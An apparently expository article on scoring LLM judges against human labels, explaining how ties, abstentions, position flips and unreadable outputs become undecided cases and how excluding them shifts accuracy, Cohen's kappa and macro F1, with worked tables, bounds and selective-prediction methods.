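# Scoring LLM Judges Only on the Cases They Decide: Kappa, Macro F1 and Coverage

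## How judges are validated and where undecided cases come from

An LLM judge is a language model that labels or compares the outputs of other models, a job human annotators used to do. Researchers validate a judge by running it on cases that people have already labelled and counting how often the labels match. This count sometimes leaves out cases. Suppose a judge and a human each mark 100 chatbot answers as correct or incorrect, and either may reply "unclear" instead. Both give a verdict on 70 answers and agree on 63 of them. For the other 30, at least one of them replied "unclear". A researcher who excludes these 30 will report 90% agreement. That figure is correct for the 70 answers, but readers can't tell from it how the judge handled the other 30.

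### Checking a judge against people

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) systematically studied LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and distinguished three set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Many judges return something simpler than a score, which Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe in *JudgeSense* as one label from a small fixed set, such as yes or no, or A or B.

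*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, includes a small validation of its judge. Six annotators each checked 30 model responses for a given rubric violation, and the judge labelled the same responses. Judge and human agreed in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, of 0.71. Pairs of humans agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

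The human–human figure matters because careful people also disagree, and a judge can hardly be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with this figure. The average kappa between humans was 0.801 on 1,994 items with three human annotations each, and 27 judges reached the top tier. A low kappa is also less concerning when humans agree about as poorly. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 responses to check a judge, and their kappa on the hardest coding question was only 0.52. Two humans reached 0.54 on the same question, so the question itself probably accounts for much of the difficulty.

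### How a case becomes undecided

A label is decisive if it is one of the substantive answers, such as yes or no, or A or B. Every other outcome is undecided. Undecided outcomes commonly arise in six ways, and the analyst who runs the validation influences most of them.

| Route | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| A tie between two answers | Judge or human |
| "Cannot assess" or "unclear" | Judge or human |
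| The verdict flips when the answers swap places | Judge, under an analyst's rule that a flip is no verdict |
| Confidence falls below a threshold | Analyst, who sets the threshold for the judge |
| Unreadable output | Judge, under the analyst's parsing rule |
| A human panel has no majority | Humans, under the analyst's voting rule |

A tie commits to neither response, but it may be the right answer when the two are equally good. How often annotators choose a tie depends heavily on the question. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels of A, B or tie for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Annotators declared a tie on 13.8% of pairs when they judged overall quality and on 94.6% when they judged safety. The tie rate also seems to depend on who is labelling. For naturalness, it ranged from 2.5% of pairs in Hindi to 95.1% in French, a difference that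 is hard to explain by the responses alone.

Judges also differ in how often they call a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave four judges the same pairs of news summaries and let them answer "Equal". DeepSeek V3.1 almost never did, while another judge did in up to 26% of its verdicts.

The label "cannot assess" can mean different things. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that a judge typically abstains because the text it is given lacks the evidence, whereas a human annotator abstains because the criterion is ambiguous for that item. When both abstain on the same case, they may therefore agree on the label but not on the reason.

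A flip shows up only if the analyst runs each pair twice, with the answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues accept a win only when the judge prefers the same answer both times, and they call any inconsistent result a tie. How many cases this affects depends on the judge and the material:

- Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured flips for 16 judges, including frontier models from early 2026. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.
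- Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, found rates of 31% to 50% on JudgeBench for four small open models.
- Zarei and colleagues found 24% to 53% on their closely matched summaries when the judge had to choose.

There is good reason to distrust a verdict that flips when the two answers swap places, because the judge has picked each answer once. If one answer is correct, the judge was right in exactly one of the two orders, which is the average result of random guessing. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, the verdict from the first order matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs where the verdict stayed the same and 47–51% of pairs where it flipped.

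A judge that may also declare a tie can choose an answer in one order and "Equal" in the other. In one of the prompt layouts that Zarei and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini named the same winner in both orders on 48.2% of pairs. It named different winners on 12.8% and switched between a preference and "Equal" on 26.4%, which leaves about 12.6% where it answered "Equal" twice. An analyst who accepts only consistent winners would discard more than half the pairs. Without the "Equal" option, the same judge named a consistent winner on 72.9%.

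Like swapping the answers, rerunning a judge can expose instability. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judges on identical inputs at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness, and their verdicts still varied between runs on roughly 21% and 7.5% of items. An analyst who requires a unanimous verdict across runs would leave all of these items undecided.

An analyst can create undecided cases on purpose by setting a confidence threshold. The judge supplies a label and some measure of confidence, and the analyst keeps the label only if the confidence is high enough. The remaining cases can go to a person. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) also mentions cascades, which send these cases to a stronger model. The analyst can raise or lower the threshold to change the number of undecided cases.

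Some cases are undecided because the judge's output is unreadable, meaning that a parser (a small program that looks for the verdict in the judge's text) finds nothing it recognises. Mikhailov and colleagues recovered valid verdicts at rates from 62.7% for Phi-4-mini to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 94.2% of 52,500 judgments were readable, but the smallest model failed on 23% of its own. In that data set, the choice between counting unreadable outputs as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed the error rate by less than 0.02 for five of seven models and by at most 0.061 for any of them. Refusals fall into the same group if the analyst checks only whether a verdict came back. Bellibatlu and colleagues record them separately, since declining to judge is different from garbling the format.

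An analyst's exclusion rules can multiply the cases lost to unusable output. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) requires a readable verdict for each prompt in both answer orders, and one invalid output removes the prompt from every comparison that involves the affected condition. Shaik and colleagues kept only pairs for which all four of their judges gave usable output. On MT-Bench, three judges each did so for at least 2,380 of 2,400 pairs, and the fourth for 1,831. Only 1,802 pairs were usable for all four, so the fourth judge's formatting problems caused nearly all the loss.

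Some software hides undecided cases from validation by using constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted verdicts. The judge then always returns a decisive label, even if it would otherwise have written something else. Villuri and colleagues checked what their judges would have written first without this constraint. Three Qwen3 models did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, although the prompt asked for exactly one character.

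The last human source of undecided cases is a panel that reaches no majority. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) defines the majority label as the one that at least two of three coders chose. With two possible labels and no abstentions, three coders always produce a majority, but with three labels each coder can choose a different one. A case can still have a majority label when one annotator abstains. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (models' tendency to agree with users), one annotator answered "Cannot decide" on each of two items, but the other two annotators agreed, so all 299 items kept a majority label. Bellibatlu and colleagues apply a stricter rule, using only preference comparisons with at least two votes and a clear majority, so the disputed ones never reach the judge.

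### The metrics, on one table of 100 cases

With two labels and no abstentions, the validation results fit in a two-by-two table. If a human and a judge each answer yes or no on 100 cases, the four cells count how many cases received each pair of answers.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Human: no | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of cases on which the labels match:

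accuracy = (45 + 35) / 100 = 0.80

Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. For each label, multiply the human's share by the judge's share, then add up the products:

chance agreement = 0.53 × 0.57 + 0.47 × 0.43 = 0.504

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.60

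A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge here has a kappa of 0.6.

Precision, recall and F1 take one label at a time and treat the human's answer as the truth:

precision = matches on the label / all cases where the judge used it

recall = matches on the label / all cases where the human used it

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

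For "yes", precision is 45/57 = 0.79, recall is 45/53 = 0.85 and F1 is 0.82. For "no", precision is 35/43 = 0.81, recall is 35/47 = 0.74 and F1 is 0.78. Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, (0.82 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.80, so every label has the same weight, however rare.

Rao and Callison-Burch note that accuracy, kappa and F1 don't show whether a judge errs towards "yes" or "no". Swapping the 8 and the 12 in the table changes none of them, although the judge goes from saying "yes" slightly too often to saying it slightly too rarely. Only precision and recall, or the table itself, show the difference.

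Kappa falls when one label dominates because chance agreement rises. If nearly every case is a "yes", two raters who almost always answer "yes" will agree most of the time, even without reading the cases. The gap between chance and perfect agreement is then small, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. Suppose the 20 disagreements remain, 10 in each direction, but both raters now answer "yes" to 85 of 100 cases, agreeing on 75 "yes" and 5 "no". Accuracy is still 0.80, but chance agreement is now 0.745 and kappa drops to 0.22. Macro F1 also falls, to 0.61, because the judge does poorly on the rare "no".

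(Norman and colleagues have this the wrong way round when they write that balanced labels raise chance agreement. Two raters with the same label frequencies have the lowest chance agreement when the labels are equally common: one half for two labels, one third for three.)

The effect appears in real data. Mikhailov and colleagues report 66.0% accuracy for a baseline which ignores the responses and always gives the most common label, against 68.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, their best judge. On macro F1, the baseline gets 28.3% and Gemini 49.4%.

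### Adding the undecided cases

Once either rater can leave a case undecided, the table needs a third row and a third column. In each cell below, the first letter is the human's label and the second is the judge's, with Y for yes, N for no and U for undecided.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Judge: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | YY | YN | YU |
| Human: no | NY | NN | NU |
| Human: undecided | UY | UN | UU |

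A decisive-only metric uses the four cells YY, YN, NY and NN and discards the other five. Three-label scoring keeps all nine and treats "undecided" as a label, so UU counts as agreement and macro F1 averages over three labels. The choice between them can change accuracy, kappa and macro F1 by different amounts.

*AMNESIA* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses a simple decisive-only metric. A biology student checked the category labels of 900 titles, answering yes 870 times and no 30 times, and a panel of three LLM judges checked the same labels. The comparison leaves out one title that the panel found ambiguous and two on which it disagreed. Omitting these three titles has a negligible effect on accuracy, but if all three were among the 30 that the student rejected, a tenth of the rarer label would be gone. Norman and colleagues use a one-sided variant, "exact match", which drops the cases where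 the human declared a tie but counts a judge's tie on any remaining case as a mismatch.

Two shares describe how much a decisive-only figure leaves out. Joint coverage is the share of all cases on which both raters gave a decisive label:

joint coverage = (YY + YN + NY + NN) / all cases

Judge coverage is the share of a given set of cases on which the judge gave a decisive label. The result depends on the set, which therefore needs to be stated. In the opening example, suppose the judge replied "unclear" on 20 of the 100 answers and the human on 15, with 5 answers in common. Both gave a decisive label on 70 answers, so joint coverage is 70%. Judge coverage is 80% over all 100 answers and 82% (70 of 85) over those the human decided.

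Joint coverage has to be counted from the cells. Rao and Callison-Burch write it as the product of the two raters' separate coverages, which is correct only if the raters abstain independently. In their own worked example, each rater abstains on 20 of 100 cases, so the product is 64%, but 70 cases remain because the two often abstain on the same ones.

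## What excluding undecided cases does to accuracy, kappa and macro F1

Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the problem with an invented table of 100 cases. A human and a judge each say whether a text meets some criterion, and either may reply that they cannot assess it. With "met" as yes, "unmet" as no and "cannot assess" as undecided, the counts are:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Judge: undecided | Total |
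|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Human: no | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Human: undecided | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

The raters chose the same label on 60 cases, including 10 that both left undecided. An analyst can exclude the undecided cases, recode them as "no" or keep "undecided" as a third label:

| Treatment | Cases | Accuracy | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
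| Exclude | 70 | 0.714 | 0.417 | 0.708 |
| Recode as "no" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 | 0.697 |
| Keep as a third label | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 | 0.579 |

After undecided cases are excluded, each rater says "yes" on 40 of the remaining 70 cases. Chance agreement is therefore (4/7)² + (3/7)² = 25/49, accuracy is 35/49, and kappa is (35 − 25) / (49 − 25) = 0.417. (Rao and Callison-Burch print 0.416, a rounding error.) With all three labels, chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365 and kappa is (0.600 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.370.

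### Three treatments, three questions

Exclusion measures how often the two raters agree when both give a definite answer. Recoding measures whether they agree on which cases are a clear "yes". Three-label scoring measures whether they agree on all three labels, including which cases cannot be decided. Rao and Callison-Burch describe these as three different estimands, meaning quantities in the population, so a larger sample would not make the three figures converge.

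Recoding "undecided" as "no" suits a system that treats the two the same way, such as a filter that publishes only answers that clearly pass. But it hides disagreements between the two labels. In the table, one rater said "no" and the other "undecided" on ten cases, and recoding counts all ten as agreements. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), which tests a language model on radiology reports, compares ways of handling its "missing" label and finds that keeping it as a separate class is more conservative. The model sometimes confused "missing" with "negative", and merging the two would have counted those mistakes as correct.

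Recoding can also move kappa in either direction. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in almost any table with three or more labels, merging some pair of labels raises kappa and merging another pair lowers it. Kappa rises when this inequality holds for the merged pair:

observed confusion / chance confusion > (1 − accuracy) / (1 − chance agreement)

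For a pair of labels, observed confusion is the share of cases on which one rater chose one label and the other rater chose the other. Chance confusion is the share expected from the raters' label frequencies alone. Merging the two labels raises kappa if the ratio of observed to chance confusion is higher for that pair than for all pairs of labels combined.

In the table above, the right-hand side is 0.400 / 0.635 = 0.63. For "no" and "undecided" the left-hand side is 0.10 / 0.14 = 0.71, so recoding "undecided" as "no" raises kappa from 0.370 to 0.394. For "yes" and "undecided" it is 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56, so recoding "undecided" as "yes" would lower kappa to 0.341. The choice of recoding matters for rubrics that mix desirable and undesirable properties. If "undecided" is recoded as "not met", the judge's abstentions count against an answer on "cites a source" but in its favour on "contains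 an error".

An analyst may also treat the two raters differently. If the human's label is the standard, a case the human left undecided cannot be scored, but the judge's abstentions are part of its performance. Excluding only the human's 20 undecided cases leaves 80, and the judge abstained on 10 of them. Counting these abstentions as misses lowers recall (to 30/45 for "yes" and 20/35 for "no") but does not change precision. Accuracy is then 0.625 and macro F1 is 0.661, compared with 0.714 and 0.708 when the judge's abstentions are also excluded.

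Medical researchers face the same choice when a diagnostic test is inconclusive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that excluding these results can leave an unrepresentative set of extreme cases, and recommends an "intention to diagnose" analysis that counts each inconclusive result as an error. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied this rule to ChatGPT's classifications of 300 masses, 155 malignant and 145 benign. It counted an inconclusive answer as a false negative if the mass was malignant and as a false positive if it was benign. A second analysis excluded the inconclusive answers.

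A wrong verdict lowers macro F1 more than a miss does, because it also lowers the precision of the other label. On the 80 cases above, intention to diagnose gives the same accuracy of 0.625 but a macro F1 of 0.619. If the software averages F1 over every label that appears in the data, "undecided" enters the average with an F1 of zero, since the human never uses it on these 80 cases, and macro F1 drops to 0.440. The phrase "we excluded cases the annotators could not decide" is compatible with all of these numbers.

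### The verdicts behind the abstentions

To assess whether excluding undecided cases inflates a judge's score, Rao and Callison-Burch use forced verdicts, the yes or no that each rater would have given if abstaining were not allowed. Every case has a pair of forced verdicts, but when a rater abstains, that rater's forced verdict is not observed. The decisive-only figure is the metric computed on the pairs where neither rater abstained, and it is compared with the same metric computed on all pairs.

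For accuracy, the difference between the two has a simple form:

decisive-only accuracy − accuracy on all cases = share dropped × (accuracy on kept cases − accuracy on dropped cases)

Excluding undecided cases therefore inflates accuracy when the forced verdicts would have agreed less often on the dropped cases than on the kept ones. The share of cases dropped is one minus joint coverage, or 0.30 in the table above.

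Suppose that 100 cases consist of 60 easy ones, on which the forced verdicts agree 95% of the time, and 40 hard ones, on which they agree 60% of the time. They agree on 57 + 24 = 81 cases overall. Now suppose that at least one rater abstains on 30 of the hard cases, and that the forced verdicts agree at the same rate on these as on the other 10. The 70 remaining cases contain 57 + 6 = 63 agreements, so decisive-only accuracy is 0.90, as in the opening example, where a researcher reports 90% agreement on 70 of 100 answers. Accuracy rises from 0.81 to 0.90 because the share of hard cases falls from 40% to 14%, although the judge is no better at either kind of case.

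Excluding undecided cases also inflates kappa. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the errors are symmetric, chance agreement is 0.5 before and after exclusion, so kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1. It rises from 0.62 on all cases to 0.80 on the decisive ones. Macro F1 equals accuracy under these conditions, so it rises from 0.81 to 0.90.

Statisticians distinguish two conditions under which such missing data do little harm. Data are missing completely at random if the dropped cases are a random sample of all cases. They are missing at random, a weaker condition, if this holds only among cases with the same observed features. In their analysis, Rao and Callison-Burch say the decisive-only figure can equal the figure for all cases under either condition, but they name only the stricter one in their recommendations. The stricter condition is right for the raw figure. In the example, the dropped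 hard cases are a random sample of the hard cases, so the data are missing at random given difficulty, but the raw figure is 0.90 instead of 0.81.

What the weaker condition offers is a way to correct the figure. An analyst who knows which cases are hard can compute agreement separately for each group and weight the groups by their original sizes: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.81. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, develop this idea for classifiers in general. They call the score on forced verdicts the counterfactual score and estimate it in three steps:

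1. On the answered cases, fit a model that predicts the score from the case's features.
2. On all cases, fit a model that predicts the probability of an answer.
3. Average the predicted scores over all cases, then correct the average using the prediction errors on answered cases. Errors on cases that were unlikely to get an answer receive more weight.

In one of their simulations, two classifiers abstain near their decision boundaries, where each is least certain. One scores 0.86 on the cases it answers and would score the same if it had to answer every case. The other scores 0.81 on the cases it answers but would score only 0.74 if it had to answer them all. Excluding the abstentions therefore shrinks the gap between the classifiers from 12 points to 5. With flexible models for steps 1 and 2, the 95% confidence interval excluded the true gap in about 5% of runs, as it should. With linear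 models, it excluded the true gap in every run, because neither relationship was linear.

Reweighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of being decided. If a judge always abstains on legal questions, for example, reweighting can't show how it would have done on them. A fixed confidence threshold creates the same problem when the judge's confidence in each case is the same on every run, because cases below the threshold are never decided.

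It also needs the data to be missing at random. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds automatically for a classifier tested on fresh data, because the classifier receives only the input and never the correct label. The same applies to an LLM judge, at least if its abstention and its forced verdict don't both depend on the same random piece of reasoning. But the proof conditions on the entire input, and an analyst who adjusts for topic and length conditions on much less. The proof also doesn't cover human annotators. Misreading a case may lead an annotator both to abstain and to answer badly if forced, and the recorded features may not show the misreading.

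*Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) covers the case where the classifier's prediction is available but the human reference label is missing. It also concludes that scoring only the labelled cases generally gives a biased estimate unless the labels are missing completely at random. A decisive-only validation of an LLM judge can be missing both judge verdicts and human labels.

The size of the bias depends on how much more often the judge abstains on hard cases. Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data*, simulated this bias for weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. They divided 100 cases into a half with high agreement and a half with lower agreement, and deleted ratings more often from the lower-agreement half. Dropping the incomplete cases raised kappa in every condition, by 0.018 to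 0.028.

The small bias reported doesn't fit the design described. According to the paper, ratings went missing three times as often in the low-agreement half, at rates of up to 45% against 15%. If so, the bias should grow steeply with the amount deleted. For the first table, it should reach about 0.08 at the highest setting, where the reported value is 0.026. The reported values would fit a constant difference of ten percentage points between the halves, so they probably describe a mild case.

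Comparisons between judges have the same problem, since each judge may abstain on different cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) removes abstentions and failed calls from its denominators and notes that its tables therefore cover different sets of cases. Choe and colleagues tested a single image classifier on real images with two confidence thresholds, 0.8 and 0.5. Both versions made the same predictions when forced to answer, but the 0.8 version scored 0.06 higher on the cases it answered, and its coverage was 20 percentage points lower. Ranking the two by their scores on answered cases would favor the 0.8 version only because of its threshold.

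### Bounds when nothing is known about the dropped cases

Often the analyst has no features to adjust for and no reason to believe that the cases are missing at random. It is still possible to say how far off the decisive-only figure could be. In the example with 63 agreements on 70 decisive cases, the 30 dropped cases could all have been disagreements or all agreements. Accuracy on all 100 cases therefore lies between:

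63 / 100 = 0.63 and (63 + 30) / 100 = 0.93

The economist Charles Manski introduced this kind of analysis in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of the interval equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which is 0.30 here. Collecting more cases doesn't narrow the interval unless the raters also abstain less. The interval for kappa is wider. With balanced labels and errors, it runs from 0.26 to 0.86, so the judge could be anywhere from poor to very good.

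Knowing one of the two verdicts in a dropped case doesn't narrow the bounds on accuracy. If the human said "yes" and the judge abstained, the judge could still agree or disagree if forced to choose. In the three-by-three table, 20 of the 30 dropped cases have one decisive label, but the bounds are still 0.50 to 0.80.

If these bounds are too wide to be useful, explicit assumptions can narrow them, and readers can see those assumptions, unlike when a report gives only 0.90. If the judge would have agreed with the human no more often on the dropped cases than on the kept ones, the upper bound falls from 0.93 to 0.90, making the decisive-only figure the best case rather than a central estimate. If forced verdicts on the dropped cases would also have agreed at least half the time, as random guessing would with two equally common labels, the lower bound rises to (63 + 15) / 100 = 0.78.

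The second assumption can fail because a judge with a systematic bias can do worse than guessing on the cases it leaves undecided. The assumption is easier to defend for verdicts that flip when the two answers swap places, because those verdicts do exactly as well as guessing whenever one answer is correct.

### When exclusion lowers kappa

So far exclusion has made the judge look better. It can also do the opposite, and one way is by removing most of the rarer label. Suppose the forced verdicts on 100 cases are those in the left-hand column below, and that the raters then abstain on ten of the cases:

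| | Forced verdicts, all cases | Decisive cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 80 | 80 |
| Human yes, judge no | 5 | 4 |
| Human no, judge yes | 6 | 4 |
| Both no | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Macro F1 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The dropped cases were harder than average, with the judge and the human agreeing on only 7 out of 10, so accuracy rises. But the human would have answered "no" to nine of the ten, and only six such cases remain. "Yes" now makes up 93% of each rater's labels, so chance agreement rises from 0.75 to 0.88 and kappa falls by almost half. Macro F1 also falls, because the F1 for "no" drops from 0.62 to 0.33.

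This pattern is plausible in practice, because if violations of a rule are rare and hard to recognise, the doubtful cases will contain many of them. The decisive-only kappa then also becomes sensitive to single verdicts. If the judge had caught one more of the remaining "no" cases, accuracy would have risen by 0.01, macro F1 by 0.07 and kappa by 0.13.

When only the judge abstains, the human's labels for the dropped cases can still help restore the label frequencies. A variant of kappa proposed by Kilem Gwet, which de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) examine in *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, uses these labels. It computes observed agreement on the complete cases but estimates chance agreement from every label that either rater gave, leaving out cases that both skipped. In the example, it gives a chance agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.55, very close to the 0.56 for the forced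 verdicts. This is partly luck, because observed agreement (0.91 instead of 0.89) and chance agreement (0.80 instead of 0.75) are both still too high, and the two errors happen to cancel. When both raters abstain on the same cases, there are no extra labels to use, so the variant doesn't help.

Exclusion can also hide something the judge does well. Suppose human and judge both say "undecided" on the same 45 cases and on no others:

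| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Judge: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Human: no | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Human: undecided | 0 | 0 | 45 |

On the 55 decisive cases, accuracy is 0.82, kappa 0.39 and macro F1 0.69. Including undecided cases as a third label raises accuracy to 0.90, kappa to 0.83 and macro F1 to 0.80. The judge identifies undecidable cases perfectly but is weak at separating the few "no" cases from the many "yes" cases, and kappa on the decisive cases reflects only that weakness. That kappa may be the right measure if the judge will see only decidable cases, but it describes the judge poorly if part of its job is to pass doubtful cases to a person.

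### Whether "undecided" carries information

Simulations provide a serious argument for exclusion. de Raadt and colleagues started with eight complete tables of 100 cases, with kappas of about 0.40 or 0.80, and deleted between 5% and 30% of ratings. They then recomputed kappa in two ways, by dropping incomplete cases and by treating "missing" as an ordinary label, and compared each result with the original kappa.

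When ratings went missing completely at random, exclusion recovered the original kappa almost exactly, while the extra label gave values that were far too low. When only ratings in one category could go missing, the error from exclusion ranged from −0.04 to +0.06, still much smaller than the usual error from the extra label. The study recommends exclusion under either condition and advises against the extra label in general.

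It is easy to see why the extra label does so badly here. Take two equally common labels, an original kappa of 0.80 (so 90% agreement), and two raters who each lose 30% of their ratings at random:

- Both ratings survive on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, and the raters agree on 90% of those, or 44.1% of all cases.
- Both ratings are missing on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which counts as agreement.
- Total agreement is 53.1% and chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 33.5%, so kappa is 0.29.

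This matches the simulation, where the estimate was 0.505 too low. Two raters who would have agreed almost perfectly get a poor kappa because their ratings are missing on different cases.

The result does not transfer directly to LLM judges, for two reasons. In the earlier example, leaving out hard cases inflated agreement, but in these simulations a rating never goes missing because the case is hard. The study also treats the original complete table as the truth, so a missing rating can't be a correct answer. Unlike a random gap in the data, a human's "cannot assess" or a tie between two equally good answers may well contain information about the case.

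Medical statisticians make a similar distinction. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, reports a proposal to separate uninterpretable results, such as a blurred image, from valid results that fall between positive and negative. Uninterpretable results resemble missing values, while intermediate results are real measurements that don't settle the diagnosis. By analogy, output that a parser can't read is an uninterpretable result, and a considered "cannot assess" is an intermediate one. The analogy is imperfect because a judge may produce unreadable output more often on long or confusing cases.

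An analyst can look for signs that abstentions aren't random by merging "yes" and "no" into one label, "decided", and computing kappa for decided versus undecided. Randomly missing ratings give a kappa of about 0, as in the simulation. The table with 45 shared undecided cases gives 1. Rao and Callison-Burch's table gives 0.375, so their two raters tend to abstain on the same cases but far from always. A clearly positive value is evidence that abstentions depend on something in the cases, which makes three-label scoring more informative and exclusion more suspect. A value near 0 doesn't show that exclusion is safe, because the judge may abstain on cases that are hard for it and the human on different cases that are hard for people.

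### Why correcting for chance does not correct for selection

Researchers often report kappa because raw agreement makes judges look too good. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 models they tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, compared with a raw agreement of 0.849. Although kappa is stricter than raw agreement, it does not necessarily guard against a favourable choice of cases.

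Kappa computed only on decided cases does not reflect how many cases were excluded, because observed agreement and chance agreement are both calculated from the cases that remain. A kappa of 0.80 can occur whether the raters left 2% of cases undecided or 50%. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018), a reanalysis of Italy's national research assessments, raises this objection to calculating kappa after deleting inconclusive or missing ratings.

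Correcting for chance can enlarge the distortion. If excluding undecided cases raises accuracy but leaves chance agreement unchanged, kappa rises by the increase in accuracy divided by (1 − chance agreement). With balanced labels, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa rises twice as much as accuracy. This is why exclusion inflated accuracy by 0.09 and kappa by 0.18 in the example with easy and hard cases. If chance agreement were 0.75, kappa would rise four times as much as accuracy.

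Accuracy depends only on how often the raters agree, so excluding cases changes it only if the agreement rate on those cases differs from the rate on the rest. Kappa and macro F1 also depend on which labels the excluded cases would have had, so they can change even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose the forced verdicts on 100 cases are 40 both yes, 40 both no and 10 disagreements in each direction, giving an accuracy of 0.80, a kappa of 0.60 and a macro F1 of 0.80. If 50 cases are then excluded, consisting of 5 both yes, 35 both no and 5 disagreements in each direction, accuracy stays at 0.80 because agreement is 80% in both the excluded and the remaining cases. But the remaining cases are mostly "yes", so kappa falls to 0.375 and macro F1 to 0.69. For kappa and macro F1 to stay the same in general, abstention must be unrelated to both agreement and the labels.

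## How selective prediction scores a system that may abstain

Selective prediction, a field that long predates LLM judges, treats abstention as part of a system's performance and reports two figures together. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the table of 100 cases that Rao and Callison-Burch constructed, the human decided 80. On these 80, the judge was right 50 times, wrong 20 times and abstained 10 times. Its coverage is 70/80 = 0.875 and its selective risk is 20/70 = 0.286. Its selective accuracy is 0.714, the same as the accuracy after excluding the undecided cases.

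### When to abstain

C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a machine that reads characters should reject one instead of guessing. Suppose an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. If the system's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, and the rule is:

abstain if 1 − p > c

With c = 0.3, the system answers only when it is at least 70% likely to be right. If there are two labels, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so a system with c above 0.5 never abstains.

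Often nobody can say how heavily to penalize an abstention. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reports that Chow's 1957 paper also solved the problem with a cap on the abstention rate instead of a penalty. This version suits a team whose reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes another version, from 2005, in which the system answers as many cases as it can while keeping selective risk below a target. All of these versions lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system answers the cases it is most likely to get right and abstains when that likelihood falls below a threshold.

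Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed how to calculate the error rate from the abstentions alone. Suppose that lowering the threshold c from 0.30 to 0.29 makes the system abstain on 100 more cases. Each had an error probability of about 0.3, so about 30 would have been errors. Adding up such counts over all thresholds gives the total number of errors, so an analyst could in principle validate an LLM judge without human labels. But this works only if the judge's probabilities are right, and the analyst needs labels to check that.

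Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each label. For example, a judge that is overconfident only when it answers "yes" would need a higher threshold for "yes" than for "no".

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied risk targets to deep networks. They started with a trained classifier and a measure of its uncertainty, and searched only for the threshold at which it should abstain. An analyst can do the same with an LLM judge without retraining it.

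The confidence score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ranking from calibration. A judge that reports 70% confidence on every case and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A judge that is far too confident on every case can still be useful if its confidence is lowest on the cases it gets wrong.

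### The risk-coverage curve

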